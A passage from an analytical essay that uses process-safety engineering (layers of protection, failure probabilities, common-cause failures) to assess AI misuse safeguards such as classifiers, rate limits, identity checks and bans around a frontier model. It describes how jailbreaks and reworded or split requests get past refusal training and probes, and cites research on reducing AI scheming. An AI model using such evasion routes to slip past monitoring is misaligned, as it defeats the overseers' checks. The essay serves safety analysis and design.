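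Much of what providers call monitoring is of the second sort. Ziosi and colleagues classify monitoring mainly as detection and escalation, not as direct risk reduction. They say its value depends on whether a signal reliably leads to a timely response, such as human review, restricted access, or a rollback to an earlier version of the system. Claude's assessments of its own conversations, which help reviewers decide what to read, are closer to a smoke detector than to an interlock. The assessments would become part of an engineered control if a high score automatically stopped the conversation.

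Classifiers need more upkeep than most industrial devices, such as fume hoods, because they may need retraining whenever attackers find a new approach. NIOSH associates continuing human effort with the lower ranks, so this upkeep counts somewhat against classifiers. However, the provider does this work, not the person whose behaviour the rule is meant to restrain.

The phrase "enforced usage rule" is also a problem. Fable 5's classifiers block even authorised penetration testing, which the policy allows, so they enforce a different rule from the written one. Where no classifier covers a forbidden use, the policy still depends on users' compliance and on any action the company takes later. Automation therefore adds an engineered control alongside the written rule, which remains an administrative control.

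### Signs, cameras and speed limiters

Speed limits show that automating enforcement does not remove the need for compliance. A 30 km/h sign is an administrative control because it works only if drivers read it and slow down. A speed camera automates enforcement. It measures the car's speed, photographs the number plate and can start the process of issuing a fine without a police officer. But a fine for driving at 60 km/h comes too late to protect a child who was crossing the road when the car passed. The camera prevents accidents by giving drivers a reason to slow down next time, so it still depends on their choices.

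Heavy lorries in the European Union have engine limiters set at 90 km/h, and pressing the accelerator has no effect above that speed. The limiter works without information about the road or the driver's intentions, so it doesn't stop a lorry from driving at 60 km/h through a village where the limit is 30.

Intelligent speed assistance is meant to solve that problem by reading road signs, often with the help of a digital map. The European Union has required it in new cars since July 2024, though drivers can override it. A stricter version could cut engine power at the posted limit and allow no override. When it read the sign correctly, the driver would have no choice, as with a limiter. If mud covered the sign, or the system read 30 as 80, the driver could speed, and the only control left would be the sign itself. This stricter version falls between the sign and the limiter, and it is the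 closest match to a classifier.

The comparison is too favorable to the classifier. AI users write the text that the classifier reads and can alter it beforehand, whereas drivers do not usually control what the signs look like.

| Mechanism | Nearest road measure | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks replies | Speed control that reads signs | Engineered, for the misuse it recognises |
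| Rate limit | Engine limiter | Engineered, for the quantity of use |
| Identity check | Car that starts only for a licensed driver | Engineered at entry, administrative afterwards |
| Account termination | Speed camera, followed by seizure of the car | Administrative for the first offence, a partial barrier to later ones |

The rate limit is arguably the clearest example of an engineered control, because the system blocks use above the limit whatever the user writes. It is also the least selective. It applies the same cap to harmless and harmful use, just as a lorry's speed limiter applies the same maximum speed in a village as on a motorway.

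An identity check blocks people who cannot produce an acceptable document from using the capability. It works on everyone else by deterrence, because they know the provider can identify them, much as a number plate discourages drivers from fleeing after an accident. The deterrent part is an administrative control.

A cap that runs on the provider's servers and software that refuses an expired passport are closer to a speed governor and a locked door than to work practices. NIOSH's examples of administrative controls include adjusted line speeds and limits on access, which seem to count against calling either one an engineering control, but those examples describe work practices. A supervisor can slow a conveyor belt, and someone on the next shift can speed it up again. Users cannot raise the cap or talk their way past the passport check.

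Account termination can only deter the conversation that leads to a ban, and it deters only people who value the account. Closing the account then blocks further requests from it without anyone's cooperation, but the strength of this control depends on how hard it is to open another account.

### Whether fallback counts as substitution

Fable 5's fallback to a weaker Opus model might seem to be substitution, which ranks second in the hierarchy of controls, just above engineering controls. If it is, Anthropic could claim that rank for a mechanism that looks like a guard, which is an engineering control.

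The claim fails because Fable 5 is still available. A printer that changes to plant-based ink no longer has solvent ink in the building, so its workers' safety doesn't depend on detecting anything. If a press instead held both inks and switched to the safer one when a sensor detected a worker nearby, anyone the sensor missed would breathe solvent. That press would have an engineering control whose final element is a change of ink. Fallback works the same way, because an attacker whom the classifier misses gets an answer from Fable 5.

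Anthropic has used real substitution at other times. According to the company, in April 2026 it released Mythos Preview, an earlier model of similar capability, only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, so the public had to use weaker models for every task. The public also had to use weaker models when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June. During the suspension, an attacker could not get Fable 5's help by rewording a request, because the model was not available to the public. But nobody else could use it either, even for work unrelated to security.

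Fable 5's safeguard for biology was originally closer to substitution than its safeguard for hacking. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so users had something close to an Opus service for those subjects. The classifier mainly had to recognise the subject, which is easier than telling a dangerous experiment from a harmless one. The narrower block in August moved the safeguard away from substitution by making safety depend on finer distinctions, though this may well have been a good trade-off.

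### Rules and technology that removes choice

Legal theorists have long distinguished between forbidding an action and making it impossible. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, Lawrence Lessig (1999) describes four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means the design of the software. Law usually works by threatening a penalty afterwards, and it influences only people who know about it. Architecture doesn't depend on that knowledge, so a lock keeps out even a thief who has never heard of the law against burglary.

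In *Law, Technology and Society*, Roger Brownsword (2019) distinguishes rules from what he calls technological management by the message people receive. A rule concerns what they ought to do, or what would be prudent given the penalty, whereas technological management concerns only what they can and cannot do. On this account, the driver of a car with a speed limiter is not obeying the limit, because obedience requires the option of disobeying. If so, the argument for promotion is right that the kind of control changes when a provider replaces a warning with a block.

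Jonathan Zittrain (2008) is more worried about the consequences. In *The Future of the Internet*, he argues that a company that keeps control of a product after selling it can prevent forbidden uses in advance instead of pursuing people later. He calls the extreme case perfect enforcement. It leaves no room for authorities to overlook harmless violations, and it can lock in mistakes because nobody can break a bad rule and then defend that choice in court.

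These distinctions fit a single blocked reply well but the whole system less well. A classifier still leaves determined attackers with a choice, since they can reword the request, split it into parts or try another company's model. It removes the choice most completely for people who ask plainly and stop when refused, such as the security consultant with a client's written permission. These users would probably have obeyed the written rule anyway, so much of the choice the classifier removes is taken from people who needed little restraint.

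Rules are also still needed to protect the technology. Anthropic's policy forbids jailbreaking because its classifiers cannot fully prevent it, just as a 1998 United States law forbids breaking the digital locks on films and music. In Lessig's terms, the company uses a rule to support an architecture that it introduced because rules were too weak. Zittrain's concern about mistakes still applies, and imperfect enforcement may make the problem worse. Classifiers miss some attacks, so providers widen their safety margins and block more honest users.

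### A hierarchy designed for AI

Some safety engineers have tried to rank AI controls directly instead of borrowing a hierarchy from the workplace. *AI Guardrails*, a white paper by John McDermid, Kester Clegg, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, proposes five ranks. The top ranks go to controls that are external to the AI system and that engineers can assure. When the University of York announced the paper, it asked whether "guardrails" is too simple an idea for the ways engineers control risk (*New white paper*, 2024).

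The University of York applies the requirement for assurance, meaning justified confidence, to human controls as well, because people need reasons to trust that whoever or whatever supervises an autonomous system is effective and reliable. Neither putting a person in charge nor removing them is therefore enough to justify approval.

A rate limit meets this standard well because it is ordinary code outside the model, with a maximum that engineers can calculate and test. The mechanical limits on speed and force that Anthropic asks for around dangerous machinery also meet it well. A classifier meets it less well. It is partly separate from the model, but one of Fable 5's two stages uses the model's activations and the other is a language model. McDermid and colleagues warn about using models to guard similar models. Nobody can yet examine a learned network and establish which harmful requests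 it will miss.

Most of the difficulty lies in detection. According to the University of York, when something goes wrong, an autonomous car may need only tens of seconds to reach a low-risk state by slowing down and pulling over, while an autonomous ship may need several days to reach port, unless it can safely stay where it is. A chatbot can stop replying almost at once, and engineers can test that step quite thoroughly. However, an AI agent that stops halfway through changing a company's database may leave problems behind.

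Whether engineers can assure a control depends on its design, such as whether a device follows a fixed limit or a pattern learned from millions of examples. Whether they have assured it is a separate matter, and a well-designed limiter that nobody has tested should not get the benefit of tests on another one. This distinction is one response to the possible objection that York's approach mixes the kind of control with the evidence for it, since a better way to test classifiers could raise an existing classifier's rank without any change to its design.

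### Rank and credit

A control's rank depends on how it works, and its credit depends on how well someone has shown it to work. Suppose two providers place classifiers of the same design in front of similar models, and one classifier misses 20% of realistic misuse attempts while the other misses 1%. Both are engineered controls, but these results could support a credit of at most 5 for the first and 100 for the second, provided that each classifier also qualified as an independent protection layer. A third provider that used the same design but had never measured its classifier's misses would have a control of the same rank and no basis for claiming either figure.

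The credit a control gets also depends on the scenario, even though its rank stays the same. A rate limit can slow a mass scam, but against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, it has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 and so gets no credit. The rate limit has not malfunctioned, and it is an engineered control in both cases.

Even controls at the top of the hierarchy are not guaranteed to work. Removing dangerous material from training data resembles inherently safe design, since a model that never acquired a capability needs no classifier to block it. But Ziosi and colleagues report that although this filtering may produce models that robustly lack knowledge of complex scientific subjects, it has so far not been as effective against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They therefore doubt that developers can choose AI safeguards by their place in a hierarchy before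 testing them.

A developer can also have evidence of risk reduction without adding a guard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which additional training reduced the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unapproved goals, from over 10% to under 1% in the cases they tested. This reduction came from changing the model itself, and it doesn't measure how often a classifier would catch a person asking for ransomware.

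Because a blocking classifier is automated, it can be called an "engineered" control, and it is reasonable to expect it to restrain people whom a written policy would not. But automation alone does not establish how much the classifier reduces risk. Similarly, the trip on Chambers's tank received no more credit than the human layers beside it just for being automatic.

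## Detecting misuse in time to stop it

A petrol tank's automatic shut-off does not count as a safeguard if the valve closes after the petrol has spilled. Engineers call the time available to a safeguard the process safety time. It runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from the international standard IEC 61508. A protection layer has to detect the specific hazard, decide what to do, and act within the process safety time.

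Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts timing later, when the level reaches the shut-off trigger, because nobody may know when the original fault began. The response time is the sum of the sensor, logic and final element response times, and a common rule of thumb keeps it below half the process safety time. If petrol would reach the brim 20 minutes after passing the trigger level, the gauge, logic and valve should together take less than 10 minutes. The margin allows for ageing, since fouling can make a valve stick and close more slowly each year.

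The event that ends the process safety time is harder to identify for an AI service. Suppose someone obtains a procedure for making a toxin and uses it six months later. If the process safety time runs until the poisoning, it is six months, and a ban the next morning counts as prompt even though the person still has the procedure and the provider has no further means of preventing the poisoning. An analyst should therefore treat delivery of the answer as the hazardous event. Chemical engineering has a precedent. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recall that several of the method's originators graded accidents by the amount and condition of the material released, and left the later chances of ignition and death out of the calculation.

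### What each mechanism can do before the deadline

A blocking classifier can meet this deadline because it can act before the user receives the reply. But when the model works as an agent, useful results build up over many turns, and the deadline is less clear. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on its cyber evaluations when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. In the ExploitBench runs, however, the flag came only after 27 turns on average. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the attacker has by then. For instance, a reliable way to crash the browser engine might be enough for a weaker model to finish the exploit.

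An identity check acts earlier still, so speed is not its difficulty, but it does not detect the hazard itself.

A ban takes effect only after the attacker has received the answer that prompted it. If that answer is enough to cause the harm, the ban's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1, however quickly the provider closes the account. A ban can still cut off further help when the attacker needs days more of it, and its value then depends on how much of the work the attacker has finished.

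Rate limits don't detect misuse, but they can give a layer that does more time to act. The nearest industrial equivalent is a dike, the wall around a storage tank that holds spilled liquid. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, gives engineers the memory aid "Detect, Decide, Deflect" and exempts dikes and other passive barriers from the first two steps. A typical dike holds 110% of the largest tank's contents, which is enough for a leak from a tank that nobody is filling. If a pipeline keeps pumping, the dike eventually overflows, so it only delays the spill. The protection layer must then include a way to detect liquid in the dike and stop the pipeline, and the analyst adds the probability that those steps fail to the probability that the dike fails.

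The same reasoning applies to a cap that allows 50 requests at once and 50 more each minute. Someone who wants to generate 100,000 personalised scam messages from one account, one per request, needs about 33 hours. If the provider detects the campaign and closes the account after 12 hours, the scammer has about 36,000 messages, so the cap and detection together have prevented 64% of the output. If detection and review take two days, they have prevented none of it. If the cap fails 1% of the time and timely detection fails 20% of the time, Dowell's addition gives the pair a PFD of about 0.21, which supports a credit of less than 5 even though the cap rarely fails.

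Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 rests on the same idea. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make the remaining ones slow and resource-intensive enough that it can detect and stop them "before they are used at scale". The plan makes sense against mass fraud or a long hacking campaign, but not against someone trying to get a single dangerous answer.

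### When almost everyone is innocent

Stopping misuse in time usually means acting on a detector's flags before anyone has checked them, and because serious misuse is rare, most of those flags can be false. Suppose that 10 million sessions, each by a different person, include 10 malicious ones. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce, on average, about 10 true flags and 100,000 false ones, or roughly 10,000 innocent users flagged for each offender.

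The general formula is

genuine share of flags = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of sessions that are malicious, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. Here p is one in a million, d is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so about one flag in 10,000 is genuine. Catching all ten malicious sessions would scarcely change that. Only a lower rate of mistakes does.

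| Harmless sessions flagged | False flags in 10 million sessions | Genuine share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% |

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) does not account for these false flags. Its multiplication uses only the detector's miss rate, which is 1% of malicious sessions whatever action a flag triggers. The false flags matter when the provider chooses what a flag should do.

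A detector can be accurate enough to justify rerouting replies to a weaker model but far too inaccurate to justify closing accounts. Suppose it raises about 10,000 false flags for each malicious session it stops, a needless reroute costs a user the equivalent of $1 in time, and a needless ban costs $2,000 in lost work. Rerouting then costs innocent users about $10,000 per malicious session stopped, which is worthwhile if the session would have led to a serious attack. Closing accounts on the same flags costs them about $20 million per offender. Bans also prevent less harm, because rerouting has already withheld the answer and a ban stops only what the offender would have done next with that account.

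If a person must check each flag before a ban, false flags lengthen the layer's response time, much as fouling slows a valve. At five minutes each, 100,010 flags take about 8,300 hours to check. Fifty reviewers working seven hours a day would need 24 days, by which time the scammer in the earlier example would have finished several times over.

### How often the safeguards trip by mistake

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate f for Fable 5. The launch figure was fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, or fewer than 500,000 in 10 million. If attackers are as rare as in the example, nearly all of the affected users meant no harm. The number of mistaken fallbacks depends on how a mistake is defined. In process safety, a false trip is an activation when there was no hazard. The system card for Fable 5.1, the September successor, counts as false positives only blocked uses that the classifier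 "is not intended to block". Blocking a consultant's authorised penetration test is therefore a false trip in process-safety terms, but Anthropic counts it as correct operation.

The gap between the two counts can be especially wide in biology. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected legitimate users to find this frustrating. It says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Part of the difficulty is that a request from a vaccine or drug laboratory can look just like one from a weapons programme. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

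Biology fallbacks fell 85% after the August update. If the classifiers faced comparable traffic before and after it, about 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later. The remaining fallbacks include requests from professional biology researchers and drug developers, who have a strong claim to be harmless. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is still unusable for their work and plans to serve them through vetted access instead.

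In cybersecurity, Anthropic reduced mistakes partly by basing its rule on a distinction that a classifier can observe, which is whether code is source or compiled. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because searching those is more often an attacker's technique. In tests on earlier traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive work than Fable 5 did, though more than Claude Opus 5. A language model decided which sessions counted as defensive, and the sessions came from users of two older Opus models, so the tests are better evidence of which models block more defensive work than of how often each one does.

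A large number of user complaints is weak evidence that classifiers often flag harmless requests, because people who get an ordinary answer have no reason to post about it. In June, the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions relayed developers' reports that ordinary coding requests set off the classifiers, but noted that nobody had independently measured how often this happened.

The evidence on wrongful suspensions is thinner. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes Russian passport holders who lost their Claude accounts after completing an identity check. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers the service, and users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. No independent evidence confirms that nationality caused the suspensions, and Anthropic's published rules do not list Russian citizenship as a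 reason for suspension. One user shared an unauthenticated notice that appeared to come from the company. According to the notice, automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and staff had reviewed them. If the notice is genuine, staff did check the findings, but it is not known whether they were right.

Social media offers a larger sample of automated bans, with similar gaps in the data. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged its accounts for fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and allowed no other. The company says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, but it has not published the baseline for the 13% figure. It also says older tools were responsible for the five bans that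 reporters asked about. In another case from the article, Meta banned the organiser of a community group over alleged child-abuse material after hackers had taken over her accounts, which shows that a ban based on good evidence of misuse can still punish someone whose account was stolen.

### Pressure to loosen the control

People who face frequent false alarms look for ways around them. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reports July 2010 testimony by Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Williams said the rig's fire and gas alarm had been "inhibited" for a year before the explosion so that false alarms would not wake the crew. The US Coast Guard's investigation, quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, describes the practice more narrowly, saying that certain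 detectors still reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. In a statement carried by Fox News, the rig's owner, Transocean, denied that this was an oversight or a convenience and said that the individual alarms were in good condition and that staff monitored them from the bridge. On either account, the inhibited detectors still worked but did not warn the crew automatically, so someone on the bridge had to notice the signal and raise the alarm in time.

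People often defeat the safeguards on ordinary machines. DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports an estimate from about 1,000 safety experts that people had defeated protective devices, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. They often did so to make work simpler or faster. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* describes a later survey of nearly 850 safety professionals, in which companies whose managers tolerated the practice had more of it, and more accidents afterwards.

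Claude users cannot switch off a classifier that runs on Anthropic's servers, but they can look for wording that avoids it. When Fable 5 appeared, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) predicted that the first document security teams shared would be a list of prompts that bypass its fallbacks. If the prediction was right, attackers can use bypasses that professionals developed for honest work, and their own attempts are harder to notice among those of irritated defenders.

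The provider is also under pressure to reduce false positives, since blocked customers can take their business elsewhere. Anthropic promised at launch to reduce them as quickly as it could, and narrowed its biology and cyber safeguards within three months. But for Fable 5.1 it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become better at hacking, and accepted more mistaken blocks than with Opus 5.

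Frequent trips also make it harder to learn from any one of them. According to AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, a plant's safeguards should typically face a real demand less than once a year, and more frequent activation may indicate a flaw in the process design. Bridges and colleagues want sites to report and investigate every time a scenario reaches the last layer or two. A plant can do that for a shut-off that closes once in three years, but a provider with 100,000 flags has to sample them, and a random sample of 1,000 from the example above would probably contain no genuine attack.

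### Misuse spread over many requests

A classifier can't detect some misuse from any single exchange. A criminal preparing to extort a company might ask how its backup software deletes old copies, how to search a large file store for contracts, and how to word a firm letter about payment. Each question is ordinary on its own, so the plan becomes apparent only when they are read together.

Combining weak evidence can overcome a low base rate. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and a certain kind of question is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such question raises the odds to three in a million, which is too low to justify action. If each further question is independent evidence, thirteen of them multiply the original odds by 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, and the user is now more likely than not to be an attacker. But by then the user has already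 received twelve or thirteen answers. The calculation also fails for people whose work resembles the attack. A backup administrator asks about deleting backups all week, so the thirteenth question adds little evidence beyond the first.

A detector can combine requests only if the provider has kept them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore stored prompts and replies for 30 days on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites as one reason a jailbreak method in which the attacker submits hundreds of near-identical prompts until one gets through. It also cites state espionage and data extortion, which Anthropic's classifiers can recognise only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of business customers' credentials, which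 shows up as a change from an account's normal behaviour and so can't be detected without a record of earlier exchanges.

The rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or replies after processing them. Forrester objected that the rule overrode those agreements for the affected models, with no way to opt out. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because of privacy rules.

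The low base rate of misuse strengthens the privacy objection. To look for ten malicious sessions, the provider in the example stores 10 million. Anthropic limits the intrusion by denying all staff access to the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires otherwise. But these protections are weaker for sessions flagged by mistake. With a false-flag rate of 1%, 100,000 innocent sessions would become eligible for human reading and possibly for longer storage. A session containing a law firm's privileged documents about a hacking case is a likely candidate for a false flag.

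In September Anthropic offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated systems still examine a rolling window of traffic, but the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Flags go to the customer's staff, with no human review by Anthropic. OpenAI had announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, the month before. While Anthropic's version rolls out, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the real-time classifiers and the usage policy still apply to that traffic. Detectors that compare stored conversations cannot work without retained data, so an assessment could not count them as a safeguard for that traffic.

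Under the permanent arrangement, Anthropic's software detects possible misuse and the customer's staff decide how to respond to each flag. This works well when, for example, a thief uses a stolen password to get into a bank's account, because the bank wants to stop the thief and knows its employees' habits better than Anthropic does. The bank still needs someone on duty at weekends, or a flag raised on Saturday night will wait until Monday. If the security team that receives the flags is responsible for the misuse, it will be reviewing flags about its own conduct.

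## Counting independent layers

Independent layers must pass two tests. The event that starts a scenario must not disable the layer meant to stop it, and the failure of one credited layer must not disable another. A security team that reviews flags about its own misuse fails the first test. A provider can operate five safeguards against misuse and still have only one or two whose credits an analyst may multiply.

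### The model's own refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal training is usually the first safeguard applied to a request. Whether an analyst can credit it as a layer depends on where the scenario starts. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for ransomware in a year and it refuses 900 of them. If the scenario starts with the request, refusal training is a candidate layer with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, and 100 requests remain for the other safeguards. If the scenario starts when the model agrees to help, the starting frequency is already 100 a year, and refusal training gets no credit. Multiplying that frequency by 0.1 would count the same refusals twice. Similarly, if a petrol tank overflows because its level control failed, the level control cannot also count as protection against the overflow.

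An attack that defeats a model's refusals can also defeat a classifier that relies on that model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, including a probe that read the model's activations at a middle layer. When the harmful requests were plainly worded, the bare model gave harmful answers to about 7% and the probe blocked 89%. After an automated attack reworked the requests, the bare model gave harmful answers in 74% of attempts and the probe blocked only 30 of 800 reworked prompts, although the attack had aimed most of these at other safeguards.

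Anthropic's probes seem much harder to defeat. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human testers. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. But because the exchanges were already recorded, the testers could not adapt their attacks to the new probe, so this was an easier test than a live one.

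### Safeguards that share a detector

Engineers normally give two layers that share a sensor a single credit, as with the stuck gauge on Chambers's tank. A classifier and any ban that its flags trigger also share a sensor. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send one harmful request, and the classifier misses 10% of the requests. It blocks 900 replies, and the provider closes those 900 accounts. The other 100 users get their answers and keep their accounts. Together, the classifier and the ban get a credit of 10, the same as the classifier alone.

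The ban is more effective against someone who keeps trying. An attacker who fails 30 times before getting through has produced 30 flags, and a ban after the fifth would have prevented the successful attempt from that account. The analyst can count this as a reduction in the number of attempts, but it doesn't justify crediting the ban separately for attempts that the classifier misses.

A ban is easier to count as an independent layer when its evidence comes from another source, such as a victim's report or a pattern across weeks of conversations. If that evidence let the provider stop 40 of the 100 missed users in time, the combined credit would rise from 10 to almost 17. It is less clear whether Claude's assessments of its own conversations count as independent, because the same model answers and then rates the exchange. A prompt that got Claude to help may also lead it to rate the request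 as harmless.

Identity checks and rate limits use different inputs from the classifier. Rewording a request does not change the user's passport or the number of requests they have sent, so an input that defeats the classifier leaves both safeguards working.

A rate limit can depend on the identity check. Someone who gets 20 false identities past the check also gets 20 times the cap, and can survive 19 bans. The failure of the identity check then disables the cap too, so the analyst should credit the check and the cap as one layer. Even a separate layer may add little protection, since neither safeguard stops a criminal with a valid passport who needs a single answer.

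Sharing sensors can still be good design. *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, by Duran and Johnson, describes how Dow uses two temperature sensors on an industrial oven. The conventional design would connect one to the heating control and the other to the automatic shut-off. Dow connects both sensors to both systems, so a single broken sensor is less likely to disable either. A calibration error in both sensors could still disable both systems, so Dow uses fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of faults that lead to a failure, to work out how often it must test the equipment. The paper comes from ABB, which sells combined control and safety systems, but the point about sensors applies to any vendor's equipment.

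An AI provider could likewise send the results of several detectors to both the block and the ban. Each would then miss fewer violations, but both would still depend on the same detectors.

### When both stages must agree

Two classifiers in sequence may not count as two layers, because their combined effect depends on what the system does when they disagree. Suppose each catches 99% of harmful requests, and the system blocks a request only when both flag it. If their misses are independent, together they catch 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The miss rate roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, and the credit falls from 100 to about 50. If they miss exactly the same requests, the pair catches 99%, so in this arrangement shared misses are less harmful than independent ones.

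Requiring both classifiers to agree before blocking a request reduces false trips. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and these mistakes are independent, the system wrongly blocks only 0.01%. A system that blocked whenever either classifier raised a flag would wrongly block about 2% of harmless requests, but would miss only 0.01% of harmful ones if each classifier independently missed 1%. An analyst could consider separate credits only for this second arrangement, because there each classifier can stop a request without the other.

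The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between the two. For exchanges that its probe escalates to the classifier, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, so a high probe score can offset a lower classifier score. The probe can use a much lower threshold than a classifier that blocks replies directly, because it only sends exchanges on for a second check. In a month of real traffic, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the whole system flagged 0.05%. The low threshold also means the probe misses few harmful requests. If the probe caught 99.9% of them and the second stage caught 99% of those, the two together would catch 98.9%.

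On the recorded attacks, a weighted average of the scores from a probe and a separate classifier also worked better than either alone, and their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the result, which slightly overstates the improvement, although equal weights did nearly as well. This is evidence that combining different kinds of detector improves a single layer. To calculate a PFD, an analyst would also need the proportion of attacks that both detectors miss, which the correlation does not give because it compares only how they rank exchanges.

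### Failures with a common cause

Layers with separate detectors can still fail for the same reason. Duran and Johnson give the example of a miscalibration that affects a whole bank of redundant sensors. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to include it in a calculation is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a layer's failures whose cause also disables the other layer. For two layers that each have a PFD of p,

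combined PFD = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

The combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) of two layers is the probability of a shared failure plus the probability that separate failures coincide. Two fully independent layers with PFDs of 0.1 each have a combined PFD of 0.01, a credit of 100. If 20% of their failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Each layer's separate failures have a probability of 0.08, so the probability that they coincide is 0.08², or 0.0064. The total is 0.0264, a credit of about 38.

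| Share of failures with a common cause | Combined PFD | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.014 | 71 |
| 20% | 0.0264 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.0525 | 19 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10 |

Each additional layer with the same weakness helps less. If the same 20% of failures also disables a third layer with a PFD of 0.1, the combined PFD is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. The credit rises from 38 to 49, whereas three independent layers would have a credit of 1,000. Adding more layers with that weakness cannot raise the credit above 50. Improving the separate parts of each layer has the same limit, so to exceed 50 the provider has to remove the shared cause.

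Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. They then compare seven ways of training or designing safe AI against seven general conditions under which such methods might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the weaknesses are shared. Their analysis is theoretical and did not measure any failure rates. It covers methods related to refusal training, not classifiers or bans.

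One of their conditions, an unwillingness to pay what they call the "safety tax", also applies to enforcement. The tax is the performance and other costs that a developer accepts for safety. A provider losing customers to a less restrictive competitor might raise its classifier threshold, relax its caps and verify fewer users in the same month. The three mechanisms use different inputs, but a single commercial decision would have weakened them all.

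A flaw in the written specification can also spread to several layers. Duran and Johnson cite research by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that attributed 44% of the failures it examined to inadequate specification, more than to any other cause. A classifier's equivalent of a specification is the set of rules from which a developer generates its training data. If those rules leave out a dangerous technique, every classifier trained on them may miss it. In one set of experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the judgements of a larger classifier, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

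Fable 5 has two sets of biology classifiers. According to Anthropic, the newer set triggered on the topic itself at launch, so it could still catch a harmful request that the older set had misclassified as harmless. Anthropic narrowed the newer set in August, so it now depends on finer distinctions between harmful and harmless requests, and the two sets probably share more mistakes as a result. To count the protection from both sets, an analyst would need to know how many harmful requests get past both.

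### Guarding a model with a similar model

McDermid and colleagues warn about using models to guard similar models. Their warning makes sense if both models tend to fail on the same input, which would be a common-cause failure. This could happen in the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, where the second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that guards another Claude model.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens among safeguards for AI agents. It tested the safeguards on 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands an agent might run on a computer, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Four language models judged each action. A fifth safeguard, which used no AI, compared the text with 174 fixed patterns.

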